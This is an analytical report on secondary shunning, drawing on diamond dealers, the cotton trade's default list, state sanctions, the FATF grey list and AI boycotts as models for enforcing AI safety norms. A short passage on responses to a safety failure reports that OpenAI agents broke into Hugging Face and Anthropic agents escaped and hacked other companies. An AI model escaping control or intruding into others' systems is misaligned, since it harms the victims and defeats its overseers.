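Diamond dealers often trust each other on credit with valuable stones, which a dishonest dealer can easily hide or sell. Bernstein's earlier study, *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), describes how members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The club kept a case secret if the loser paid. Otherwise, it posted a notice in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries, and it could suspend or expel the member. A dealer who ignored one award could therefore lose access to trading halls around the world.

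Barak Richman, in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006), stressed the role of family and religion. Dealers inherited their reputations and passed them on to their children, so even a dealer close to retirement had reason to protect his reputation. Many brokers and cutters belonged to ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities, where a cheat could lose his social standing as well as his work.

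These ties did not extend to everyone who later entered the business. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how trust among New York's dealers broke down as the trade became more global and their old advantages shrank. AI companies have no comparable family ties, and their executives can leave with their fortunes before a broken promise does any harm.

### How a cotton firm gets on and off the list

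The International Cotton Association, based in Liverpool, writes contract rules for the cotton trade and arbitrates disputes. One of its presidents said 90% of the world's cotton was traded under its rules, according to Dawn's *Importers advised to trade under ICA rules*. The association itself is small, with just over 530 member firms and individuals around 2013, by its own count.

Before the association can blacklist a firm that has broken a contract, the other side has to take the dispute to arbitration, which is meant to put both parties where they would have been if they had carried out the contract. If the loser ignores the award, the winner can report it. Under the rules that the International Cotton Association (2025) adopted for 2026, the firm then has 14 days to give the directors compelling reasons not to list it.

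The directors can publish the firm's name on Part 1 of the List of Unfulfilled Awards. They can add a related firm to Part 2 only if they have evidence that it has a close relationship or a "common controlling mind" with a defaulter. The related firm gets 14 days to rebut the evidence and another 14 to appeal.

Members may not make new contracts to trade cotton with a firm on either part of the list, or to provide services to it. They may finish existing contracts if they report them within a week and send updates every six months. They may also trade with a defaulter if the only purpose is to settle a debt it owes them.

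The International Cotton Association's *Articles of Association* (2024) set the penalties for breaking the ban: censure, a fine of up to £100,000, suspension, expulsion or a combination of these. A member is also liable if a related company breaks the ban, or if the member ships cotton to a middleman when it should have known that a listed firm would get the cotton. Disciplinary committees have five members, at least one from outside the cotton trade, and decide on the balance of probabilities. Only a higher board can impose a fine above £10,000 or expel anyone.

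This is almost pure secondary shunning, and it can go further than one step because members also may not deal with expelled firms, including those expelled for selling to a defaulter. As under Stern Judging, the same kind of penalty can apply at every level, but only after a hearing each time.

The rules also give members more reason to refuse to deal with listed firms. If a buyer sends cotton on to a listed firm and later complains about the cotton's quality or weight, the seller does not have to settle the claim. Firms with unpaid awards cannot escape the rules by resigning, because the association does not accept their resignations.

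A firm gets off the list by settling the award, which the winner must immediately report to the association. A suspended member normally gets its rights back, and a past listing does not prevent a firm from joining later. Some firms stay on the list for decades. When the association removed twelve firms (*12 firms off the default list*), nine of the awards were more than twenty years old, and the oldest dated from 1988.

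### What happened when cotton prices collapsed

Cotton rose from about 85 cents a pound in August 2010 to a record $2.44 in March 2011, then fell to around $1 within months. *Defaults raise cotton value chain costs*, from the intergovernmental International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC), describes two waves of default. Growers broke contracts to sell at the old low prices as the market rose, and textile mills broke contracts to buy at the new high prices as it fell.

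A mill that had agreed to buy 1,000 tonnes at $2.20 a pound could save about $2.6 million by defaulting and buying at $1 instead. According to Fox Business' *Insight*, the threat of being listed as a defaulter often deterred defaults until 2011, but within the next two years around 185 companies from almost 50 countries ignored awards against them.

| Year | Requests for arbitration | Firms on the list |
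|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier year | About 45 | |
| 2010 | 80 | |
| 2011 | 242 | 420 late in the year |
| 2012 | 247 | More than 500 around the end of the year |
| 2013 | 76 | 662 at the end of the year |

The figures for 2011 and 2012 come from the association's *Record number of arbitrations* (2012) and *Another record year for ICA arbitrations* (2013), and those for 2013 from its *76 arbitrations 106 defaults and 30 appeals*. The list kept growing after disputes had fallen back towards normal, because arbitration takes months and the association lists firms only after they fail to pay.

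The average award had also grown, from around $300,000 before 2008 to $1.1 million. Since awards are largely based on the difference between the contract price and the market price, they roughly indicate what defaulters saved. If a listing cost a mill $1 million in lost business, that loss would have exceeded the average award before 2008 but not in 2013, even though the rules had not become weaker.

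A blacklist cannot make a firm pay money it doesn't have, and some mills had no choice but to default. The president of Bangladesh's cotton association told Fox Business that mills there were stranded when lenders withdrew credit. Many other mills honored their contracts at a huge loss or renegotiated them, which suggests that reputation or fear of legal action still influenced them.

Some defaulters bought cotton through new shell companies. The International Cotton Association named firms linked to defaulters in an advisory notice, but members could still trade with them. In June 2014, it extended the trading ban to these firms and renamed the notice Part 2 of the list (International Cotton Association, 2014).

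Some merchants also demanded deposits of 5% to 10% from Asian mills. In the crisis, the industry fell back on courts and governments. The head of cotton at Louis Dreyfus, the largest cotton merchant, threatened to take defaulters to court, and the National Cotton Council (2012) and other American trade groups asked US officials to help get awards enforced.

Being listed may also carry less stigma when many firms are listed. Dawn's *International Cotton Association declares 84 textile mills defaulters* reported that leaders of Pakistan's main textile association owned some of the 84 Pakistani mills on the list. A mill owner is unlikely to feel like an outcast when the local industry's leaders are listed too.

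### How well the list works

The International Cotton Association's *Arbitration Statistics* reports that over the past ten years, parties settled 63% of the cases brought to arbitration, before or after an award, and the other 37% ended with a listing. An earlier version of the page gave 77% and 23% over seven years, but the periods differ too much to show a trend.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the list. They omit contracts that firms honored because they feared a listing, which would understate the list's effect, but they include firms that settled because a court could have enforced the award, which would overstate it. They also count defaulters, not members punished for dealing with them, so they don't show how often the association uses its secondary penalty.

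The list is no longer growing as it did after the crash. The International Cotton Association's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2025) included 650 firms in November 2025, slightly fewer than at the end of 2013. During 2025 the association had added 54 firms and removed 22. In 2026, the same page has shown totals of both 654 and 619. The system has survived a severe shock, but hundreds of firms evidently can tolerate being listed or cannot avoid it.

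### What AI development has and lacks

| Condition | Maghribi traders | Diamond dealers | Cotton trade | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Traders in several ports, linked by letters | Members of local exchanges | Hundreds of members | A few leading developers and large cloud companies |
| Shared adjudication | Elders and courts, but no single tribunal | Club arbitrators | Association tribunals | None |
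| Clarity of the breach | Often disputed | An unpaid award | An unpaid award | Clear for some promises, disputed for the quality of tests |
| Value of membership | Work, and reliable agents abroad | Access to trading halls | Trade with members, and arbitration | No membership that dealers insist on |
| Way back | Compensate the victim | Pay the award | Settle the award | Undefined |

The AI industry has few companies, so it is easy to learn who supplies whom and to notice violations. Punishing violations is harder, though, because a cloud company that refuses a leading developer may lose one of its largest customers, whereas a cotton merchant that refuses one mill can sell to hundreds of others.

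All three trades also had an advantage that the table does not show. A cheat harmed his trading partners, so anyone who dealt with him risked being next. Suppose a sale to a listed mill would bring a merchant 6 if all went well, but the risk of another default costs 4 on average, leaving the sale worth only 2. In the earlier example of the refusal condition, a threat to a company's rating could deter deals worth up to 4.5, so it would easily deter this one.

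A developer that skips its safety tests still pays its cloud bills, so its provider would keep the full 6 and the same threat would fail. Business customers have somewhat more reason to be careful, because a developer that neglects safety may also sell them an unreliable product. But the worst harms would fall mostly on people who have no contract with the developer. Secondary shunning would therefore have to supply an incentive to avoid offenders that merchants largely had already.

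Other conditions would be easier to create. Cotton and diamond traders punish only a refusal to obey the arbitrators, which avoids arguments about who broke a contract. AI companies could do the same. A tribunal might find that a developer's tests were inadequate and order it to repeat them within 60 days. Those who deal with the developer would shun it only if it missed the deadline, and observers who disagreed about the original tests could still agree on whether it had. This would reduce the disagreement between raters that makes Stern Judging fragile.

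Someone would have to give the tribunal its authority. In cotton, firms accept arbitration in their contracts and, under the association's rules, agree to be listed as defaulters if they don't pay. Cloud providers could write a similar clause into their contracts with developers, but if only one provider required it, that provider might lose business to the others.

Such an order would also give developers a way to be readmitted, which could make others more willing to report violations, as in Ali and Miller's model of temporary exclusion. If a developer runs its AI model on its own or rented computers, the order could be to withdraw the model until it passes the tests. But a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Some safety violations therefore can't be remedied in the way that a cotton mill can always settle a default by paying what it owes.

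## Secondary sanctions and boycotts by states

A government that controls a large market can threaten companies almost anywhere, including those that never agreed to its rules, whereas the International Cotton Association can threaten only firms that want to trade with its members. Secondary sanctions therefore show what third parties do when keeping a profitable customer could mean losing something much more valuable. Third parties have often obeyed, but the target has not always changed its behavior as a result.

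### How a secondary sanction works

A primary sanction restricts the sanctioning country's own citizens and companies, as DW's *Why does the US use secondary sanctions, and do they work?* (2025) explains. For example, an American bank is barred from handling payments for a sanctioned Iranian company. A secondary sanction threatens a foreign bank that handles those payments. According to the law firm Steptoe, this threat can apply even to deals with no connection to the United States.

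The US Treasury usually begins by designating a target, which means putting it on a public list, freezing its American assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. The Treasury can then designate foreign companies that help the target, and it can also threaten whole industries with designation. Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes an August 2026 decision that exposed anyone working in Iran's digital assets, technology, gold, aviation or shipping sectors to this risk.

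Banks have most to fear from losing their correspondent accounts at American banks, which they use to make payments in dollars. In the same month, the Treasury proposed barring five branches of the Egyptian bank Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from using these accounts. According to Debevoise, the Treasury had found more than 100 possible Iranian front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. If the bank kept 1% of that, it earned about $18 million, far less than most international banks would lose if they could no longer make dollar payments.

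The proposal would also require American banks to take reasonable steps to block other foreign banks' payments involving the five branches. The penalty would thus extend to banks that kept dealing with the branches, but it would be milder than under Stern Judging. These banks would have trouble making those payments in dollars, but they would not automatically lose their own accounts.

The bank drops the target if the chance of punishment, multiplied by what the bank would lose, exceeds its profit from the target. This resembles the refusal condition for cloud providers.

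### The Arab League's boycott of Israel

The Arab League began boycotting Jewish businesses in Palestine in 1945 and continued the boycott against Israel after 1948. Its primary boycott banned trade with Israel. Under the secondary boycott, members blacklisted foreign companies that invested in Israel or otherwise contributed to its economy. A tertiary boycott extended the ban to companies that dealt with blacklisted ones. An office in Damascus coordinated the lists, but each country decided how strictly to apply them.

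Many companies chose the larger Arab market over Israel's. Coca-Cola agreed to open a bottling plant in Israel in 1966 and lost its Arab sales for more than two decades, while Pepsi stayed out of Israel until the early 1990s. Most Japanese and Korean carmakers also stayed out of Israel. Subaru was the main exception, probably because it had less business to lose in Arab countries.

Almost all of these carmakers entered Israel when the boycott weakened. *The Effect of the Arab Boycott on Israel* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1998) uses car sales data to estimate that, if the carmakers had stayed away, buyers would have lost about $790 each in 1994, or $89 million in total. That total was only about 0.1% of Israel's economic output. The boycott did not make Israel accept the League's political demands. Instead, Egypt and Jordan withdrew from the boycott after making peace with Israel, and the Gulf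 states stopped enforcing the secondary and tertiary boycotts in 1994.

The United States had meanwhile begun penalizing American companies for obeying the boycott. A 1977 law forbade them to refuse business with Israel or with blacklisted companies at a boycotting country's request, or to answer questions about their dealings with Israel. It also required them to report such requests to the government. In 1993, the medical supplier Baxter International pleaded guilty to breaking the law and paid about $6.6 million in penalties. Another law took away tax benefits from companies that took part in the boycott. *Taxed Avoidance* (Hines 1997) found that companies were less likely to comply with boycott requests when the tax penalties were larger.

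These laws penalize shunning, so a third party will shun only if it fears the boycotters more than its own government. A government could protect a national AI developer by passing a similar law against companies that refuse to deal with the developer because of safety concerns.

### European companies in Iran

In May 2018, the United States left an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and then restored its secondary sanctions. The European Union wanted its companies to stay in Iran, so it updated its blocking statute in August. The statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions without permission from the European Commission, and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause.

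Many large companies left anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share in a gas project worth almost $5 billion, on which it had spent less than €40 million by then. Total explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, Americans owned more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. The project would have had to be extraordinarily profitable to justify risking this financing and investment.

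According to Eurostat, the EU's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019, and its exports to Iran fell by more than half. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX to help businesses trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

The blocking statute had little effect because European authorities rarely enforced it, and no plausible fine could match the loss of the American market. Courts also had to consider that loss. When Telekom Deutschland canceled an Iranian bank's telephone contracts, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute could apply even though no American authority had ordered the cancellation. But the court told German judges to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause disproportionate losses for Telekom, whose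 parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

Because third parties complied with the sanctions, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million at their lowest. But Iran did not accept American demands. From 2019 it broke the agreement's limits one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the limit of 3.67%.

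The Obama administration's earlier secondary sanctions had been more successful, and DW credits them with bringing Iran to negotiate over its nuclear program. European governments had supported that campaign, and Iran could expect relief if it made concessions. It had less reason to expect relief after 2018, when the United States abandoned the agreement that had provided it. A safety rater would weaken its threats in the same way if it kept a developer's bad grade after the developer had done everything the rater asked.

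### Russia's imports and payments

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of many goods with military uses. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, estimates that the bans reduced the EU's exports of these goods to Russia by 73%, and its exports of the highest-priority goods by 93%. But increased exports to Russia from other countries offset about half of the EU's reduction in 2022 and almost all of its further reduction in 2023.

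Funke and Wende (2025), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, simulate this with an economic model of three regions: the sanctioning coalition, Russia and the rest of the world. Companies in the rest of the world can sell Russia their own products, or buy banned products from the coalition and resell them. The EU and the United States both restrict 19.1% of product categories, and at least one of them restricts 44%. The model compares the long-term effects of banning each share:

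| | 19.1% of categories banned | 44% of categories banned |
|---|---|---|
| Banned product varieties that resellers still supply | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Change in Russia's economic output | −0.609% | −1.491% |
| Change in the coalition's output | −0.013% | −0.032% |
| Change in the rest of the world's output | +0.018% | +0.048% |

A wider ban hurts Russia more, but it also makes reselling more attractive and benefits the countries that stay outside the coalition. The harm is greatest at first and shrinks as companies find new routes and substitutes.

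Funke and Wende also compare two kinds of secondary sanctions that raise resellers' costs by the same average amount. If costs rise equally for all goods, the least efficient resellers give up, but the others earn about as much as before and the average price hardly changes. If costs rise most for advanced technology, prices go up and reselling becomes less profitable. Similarly, an organization that rates AI companies but has few investigators might do better to watch a violator's supply of advanced chips than to check everyone who sells the violator anything.

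However, targeting resellers would help less if most of the replacement goods came from independent producers. Ito found only limited evidence that the same European goods reached Russia through other countries. More of the replacement goods came from suppliers such as China, India and Turkey increasing their own exports. A reseller has something to lose because it needs Western goods, but a producer with its own technology may not need them. Shunning would be similarly weak against a cloud company that used chips from companies that don't care about safety ratings.

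The United States increased its pressure on third parties in December 2023, threatening by executive order to sanction foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. In June 2024, the Treasury extended the threat to dealings with many more sanctioned Russian companies and banks. Chinese banks then began freezing payments and returning money, according to Meduza's *Russia's plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026). By November 2026, the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22%, half its 2024 peak.

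Trade continued through other payment methods. Meduza reports that Russia now receives 69% of its revenue from exports to Asia in rubles, and that many payments go through intermediaries. These routes are unreliable. An executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, complained in June 2026 that intermediary banks often rejected payments without explanation (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*).

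The threat thus changed how banks behaved and made trade more expensive for Russia, but it did not end the war. As late as April 2026, Ito saw no sign that Russia's war effort was waning. Secondary shunning would be easier to use successfully in AI, because it would only have to cost a developer more than skipping safety tests saved, which even an imperfectly enforced system might do.

### The grey list

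The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. The FATF cannot fine these countries, and it does not tell banks to apply stricter checks to all their customers there.

Many banks do so anyway, because their own regulators expect them to consider the risk and can punish them for handling criminal money. These banks may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the accounts of banks in the listed country. Each bank decides for itself using the same public list, so this is the closest of the four cases to secondary shunning in AI.

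Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimate that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Countries with weak controls might have lost investment even without a listing. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other differences between countries to adjust for, but they can't rule out every alternative explanation. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on international bank flows. The effect of a listing may therefore be smaller than the 7.6% estimate.

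Governments nevertheless take it seriously. By October 2018, the FATF had publicly identified 68 countries, and 55 of them had made the required reforms and left the process. Pakistan joined the grey list that year and left in 2022 after completing a 34-item plan.

Countries on the FATF's grey list have changed more than the targets of the other three campaigns, but the FATF also asks for less. A government can pass a law or prosecute more money launderers without giving up a war or a nuclear program, and each listed country has a plan that sets out what it must do to leave the list. A safety rater could give AI developers similar plans. It would also have to check the results, because money laundering can continue in a country that has adopted good laws.

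### Threats that leave no trace

Lists of sanctions are a poor guide to how well threats work, because a bank that obeys a threat never appears on them. Suppose the United States warns 100 banks to stop doing business with a target, and 90 comply. It punishes the other ten, two of which then comply. Someone who studied only the punished banks would find a success rate of 20%, even though 92 of the 100 eventually obeyed.

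Researchers call this selection bias. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that this bias makes economic pressure look less effective than it is, because many successful cases end at the threat stage, before sanctions are imposed. Wiśniewska (2025), in *A Game of Cat and Mouse*, concludes from the American experience with Russia that the possibility of secondary sanctions alone can deter effectively.

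But the absence of a sanction can also mean that the enforcer was afraid to act. Suppose ten of the 100 banks defy the warning, and the United States dares to punish only two. Someone who assumes that every unpunished bank obeyed will count 98 obedient banks instead of 90. In 2026, for example, the Treasury warned two unnamed Chinese banks about payments linked to Iran (Flatley, 2026, *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Secondary Sanctions Risk*). If it never sanctions them, outsiders may not learn whether the banks stopped the payments or the Treasury backed down.

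Payment data can help distinguish the two. The fall in yuan payments after June 2024 is evidence that Chinese banks obeyed, even though the United States had punished few of them. Other data show violations that lists of punished banks miss. About $9 billion of Iranian money passed through American accounts in 2024, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*. Iranians reached these accounts through foreign companies and banks.

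A rater of AI companies would need similar data. If no provider ever got a bad grade for serving violators, it might be because providers feared the grade or hid the deals, or because the rater was unwilling to mark down a company as important as Amazon.

### Third parties too important to punish

The United States used to punish even very large banks. The French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. But big penalties have been rare since 2019, according to a New York Times analysis published by Deccan Herald. The analysis found that the United States had sanctioned more than 6,000 people and companies over Russia's war in Ukraine, but fewer than 30 of them were large firms based outside Russia, and only five of those were financial firms.

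China's largest banks are especially hard to punish because cutting them off from dollars could leave American companies unable to pay Chinese factories. One expert quoted in the same analysis called these banks nearly "unsanctionable."

In August 2026, six months into a war with Iran, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast to cut off Iran's remaining trade and finance. China was buying about 90% of Iran's exported oil, but the first measures spared its major banks. President Trump was preparing to host Xi Jinping and wanted to preserve a trade truce (Tang and Amiri, *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass*, 2026). When reporters asked Bessent why he was moving gradually, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" (Axios, *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging*, 2026).

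A week after the announcement, Iranian bank branches in the UAE were still open, although the UAE government had promised to cut financial ties with Iran. Pakistan said it had no obligation to respond to unilateral sanctions (Roy and Sykes, 2026, *World mostly shrugs off Bessent’s ‘D-Day’ Iran sanctions threat*).

The Treasury did go on to sanction an Iraqi bank (IANS, *US sanctions Hong Kong, Dubai-linked networks in fresh Iran squeeze*, 2026), a bank in Turkey (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*), and Russia's VTB Bank, which it designated for helping Iran (U.S. Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). But VTB had been under American sanctions since 2022, so the new designation could do it little further harm.

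In November, the Treasury was still adding dozens of names to its sanctions list. It had also identified almost $15 billion in transactions since January 2025 that might be linked to Iran's hidden banking networks (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*).

The refusal condition suggests why Chinese banks would stop payments from Russia even if the United States hardly dared to punish them. Suppose forbidden deals would earn a bank 6, and access to dollars is worth 1,000 to a large bank but only 10 to a small one. The large bank will refuse the deals if it sees more than a 0.6% chance of losing its access, while the small bank will refuse only if it sees more than a 60% chance.

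A large bank may therefore obey a threat that the United States would probably never carry out, as long as the deals are small compared with the rest of its business. This can change if the bank's own government wants the deals to continue. If obeying the United States would bring a penalty of 50 at home, the bank will obey only if the chance of losing access to dollars is above 5.6%.

Business also moves to companies that sanctions would hurt little. The United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012, but the bank did relatively little business in dollars, so a commentator cited by Webull called the measure largely symbolic. Experts had similar doubts about the Treasury's August 2026 sanctions on small Chinese and Hong Kong companies, which had little exposure to the American financial system and which their owners could easily replace (Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong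 Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*).

The same could happen in AI. Customers could leave a small cloud provider more easily than a large one, but the small provider might specialize in serving violators and not care if other customers left. Unlike Bessent, an independent rater could give a large provider a bad grade without risking a financial crisis, but the provider's customers would bear the burden of acting on that grade.

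### What happens without a powerful enforcer

In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the United Nations to condemn Russia's invasion, but only 39 imposed economic restrictions. According to Wiśniewska, most other governments tried to benefit from trade with Russia without openly confronting the West. They rarely stopped suspicious deals on their own, but many did so under pressure from the sanctioning countries. Most of the countries that endorsed the norm were thus second-order free riders, leaving its enforcement to others unless pressured.

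The EU has also struggled to enforce its sanctions alone. It blacklisted two small regional Chinese banks in 2025 for helping Russia (Bermingham, *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia*), but an expert quoted by Deccan Herald said Europe lacks the financial leverage to enforce sanctions worldwide. If the EU cannot do this, a loose group of AI customers would probably find it even harder.

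Western banks' withdrawal from Russia is more encouraging. Their governments generally did not require them to leave, but many left because of business risks, moral objections, or pressure from shareholders and customers. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used records of individual transactions to estimate the effect on the trade of companies that had relied on these banks. Imports from Western countries fell by 48.8% and exports to them by 22.5%. The withdrawal also significantly reduced Russian exports to non-Western countries. By comparison, when the EU removed a first group of Russian banks from the payment messaging system SWIFT, imports from the EU and the United States fell by 24.2% and exports to them by 18.9%.

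Private companies can do considerable damage by refusing to deal with someone, even when no law requires it. Customers who threatened to leave a bank that stayed in Russia were practicing secondary shunning. However, the banks' governments were also imposing sanctions, so the banks may have feared future penalties. Russia also made up a much smaller share of most of these banks' business than a leading AI developer can make up of its cloud provider's.

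Of the four cases, the grey list is the best model for AI, because one public rating guides thousands of separate decisions. But those decisions depend on regulators who can punish banks that ignore the risk. In the other cases, the strongest threats were to cut third parties off from something they could not easily replace, such as dollars or the American market. Cutting off access to advanced chips might be a similar threat in AI, but chipmakers earn their money by selling them, so a government would probably have to restrict sales and act as a central enforcer.

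## Boycotts and blacklisting of AI companies, and the law on refusing to deal

Campaigners sometimes try to isolate a target that powerful governments are unwilling to punish. The campaign against apartheid in South Africa asked investors to sell shares in companies that operated there and asked American cities to stop buying from those companies. Both were forms of secondary shunning, because the companies had not made the apartheid laws. In 2026, AI companies faced a consumer boycott and a government blacklist, but neither punished a developer for breaking a safety norm.

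### Divestment from South Africa

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined how share prices moved when lawmakers or shareholders pressed companies to leave South Africa, and when companies announced that they were leaving. It found little discernible effect on these companies or on South Africa's financial markets. Shares mostly passed from investors who objected to apartheid to investors who didn't. The new owners got the same dividends, so they had little reason to pay less.

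Price movements around an announcement miss anything investors already expected, and they can't measure the political effect of being treated as an outcast. Even so, the result suggests that selling an AI developer's existing shares would put little pressure on it.

City purchasing rules threatened companies' sales instead of their share prices. By the end of 1989, 26 states, 22 counties and more than 90 cities had taken binding economic measures against companies active in South Africa. Some of these governments refused to buy from the companies or favored their competitors. South Africa was a small market for most American companies, so a few large city contracts could be worth more than their business there. Around 200 companies left in the second half of the 1980s, although some kept part of the business. General Motors, for example, sold its South African operation to local managers,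 who went on building its cars under license.

Lenders did more immediate damage. In July 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. By September, the government had frozen repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were worried about unrest and losses as well as their reputations, so campaigners were only partly responsible. But a borrower that needs new money can't replace a lender as easily as a company can replace a shareholder. AI developers that must raise tens of billions of dollars are in a similar position.

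### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign asks people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. Some also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool based on an OpenAI model. The organizers said about 17,000 people had signed pledges.

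The campaign grew much faster after February 27, 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours. The organizers soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this count included people who had only shared news of the boycott. In June, the organizers counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Neither figure shows how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

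App data are better evidence. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295%, while downloads fell by 13%. Anthropic's Claude benefited. It overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, and its downloads quadrupled in ten days.

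The effect on OpenAI's revenue was probably small. Alberto estimates the loss if 10 million people left, which he thinks is more than actually did. If 5% of them had been paying about $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so even 2.5 million departures would have been less than 0.3% of them.

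It is hard to tell how much of the effect lasted. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before February, so later losses may have had other causes. The boycott was still active in June (Caswell 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). The organizers have since brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped create (QuitGPT, *Bleeding the Future*).

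QuitGPT is weak evidence about enforcing safety norms, because its complaints were mainly political and military. It was also primary shunning, since people left the developer itself. In a secondary boycott, customers would have left Microsoft or Oracle because those companies rent computers to OpenAI. That would have been a much bigger sacrifice than switching chatbots, which takes a few minutes and may cost nothing.

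Users also had trouble judging the deal that angered them, because outsiders had no reliable way to check claims about it. Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's chief executive said the contract included technical safeguards, but many people didn't believe him.

### Responses to a safety failure

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This was a better test, because it was a safety failure with an obvious victim. There is no clear public sign that a major customer, cloud provider or investor left OpenAI because of it, though some may have left quietly or negotiated stricter terms. OpenAI was still considering a stock market listing in June, so there was probably no public share price to show investors' first reaction.

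Customers who wanted to leave would also have had to find a safer alternative. Hiscott and colleagues reported that agents from Anthropic had also escaped and hacked into other companies that summer. If customers consider every leading developer equally bad, no developer gains business by being more careful.

The same problem affects the boycott that the AI critic Gary Marcus proposed in September. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading laboratories are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks. He cites an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

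Unlike QuitGPT, this boycott is about safety. But it targets generative AI as a whole, so a developer that tested its models thoroughly would lose the same customers as one that didn't. The boycott might slow the industry by reducing its revenue. To enforce a particular norm, the organizers would have to say what a developer could do to get its customers back.

### What the Pentagon told contractors to do

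The Pentagon had far more power over third parties than QuitGPT did, and it used that power against Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

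Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude before it designated Anthropic. On February 27, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Under those terms, a company that made parts for fighter jets would have had to stop using Claude for payroll too.

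The formal designation in March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying sensitive military systems. A memo from the department's chief information officer then gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative to Claude. But Hegseth didn't withdraw his broader order, so contractors had reason to worry about both.

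Many companies responded quickly to the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Lockheed Martin said it would comply and expected little disruption (Fortune, 2026). Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in defense startups said ten of his companies had backed away from Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Others waited for formal guidance. One founder quoted in Upstarts Media's *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown* planned to keep writing code with Claude because the finished product did not contain it.

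The pressure also reached companies outside defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a partner that replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their relationship with the company.

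Even contractors that disagreed with the Pentagon could have reason to obey it. Like the large banks that fear losing access to dollars, they could decide that even a small risk to their defense work outweighed the benefits of keeping Claude.

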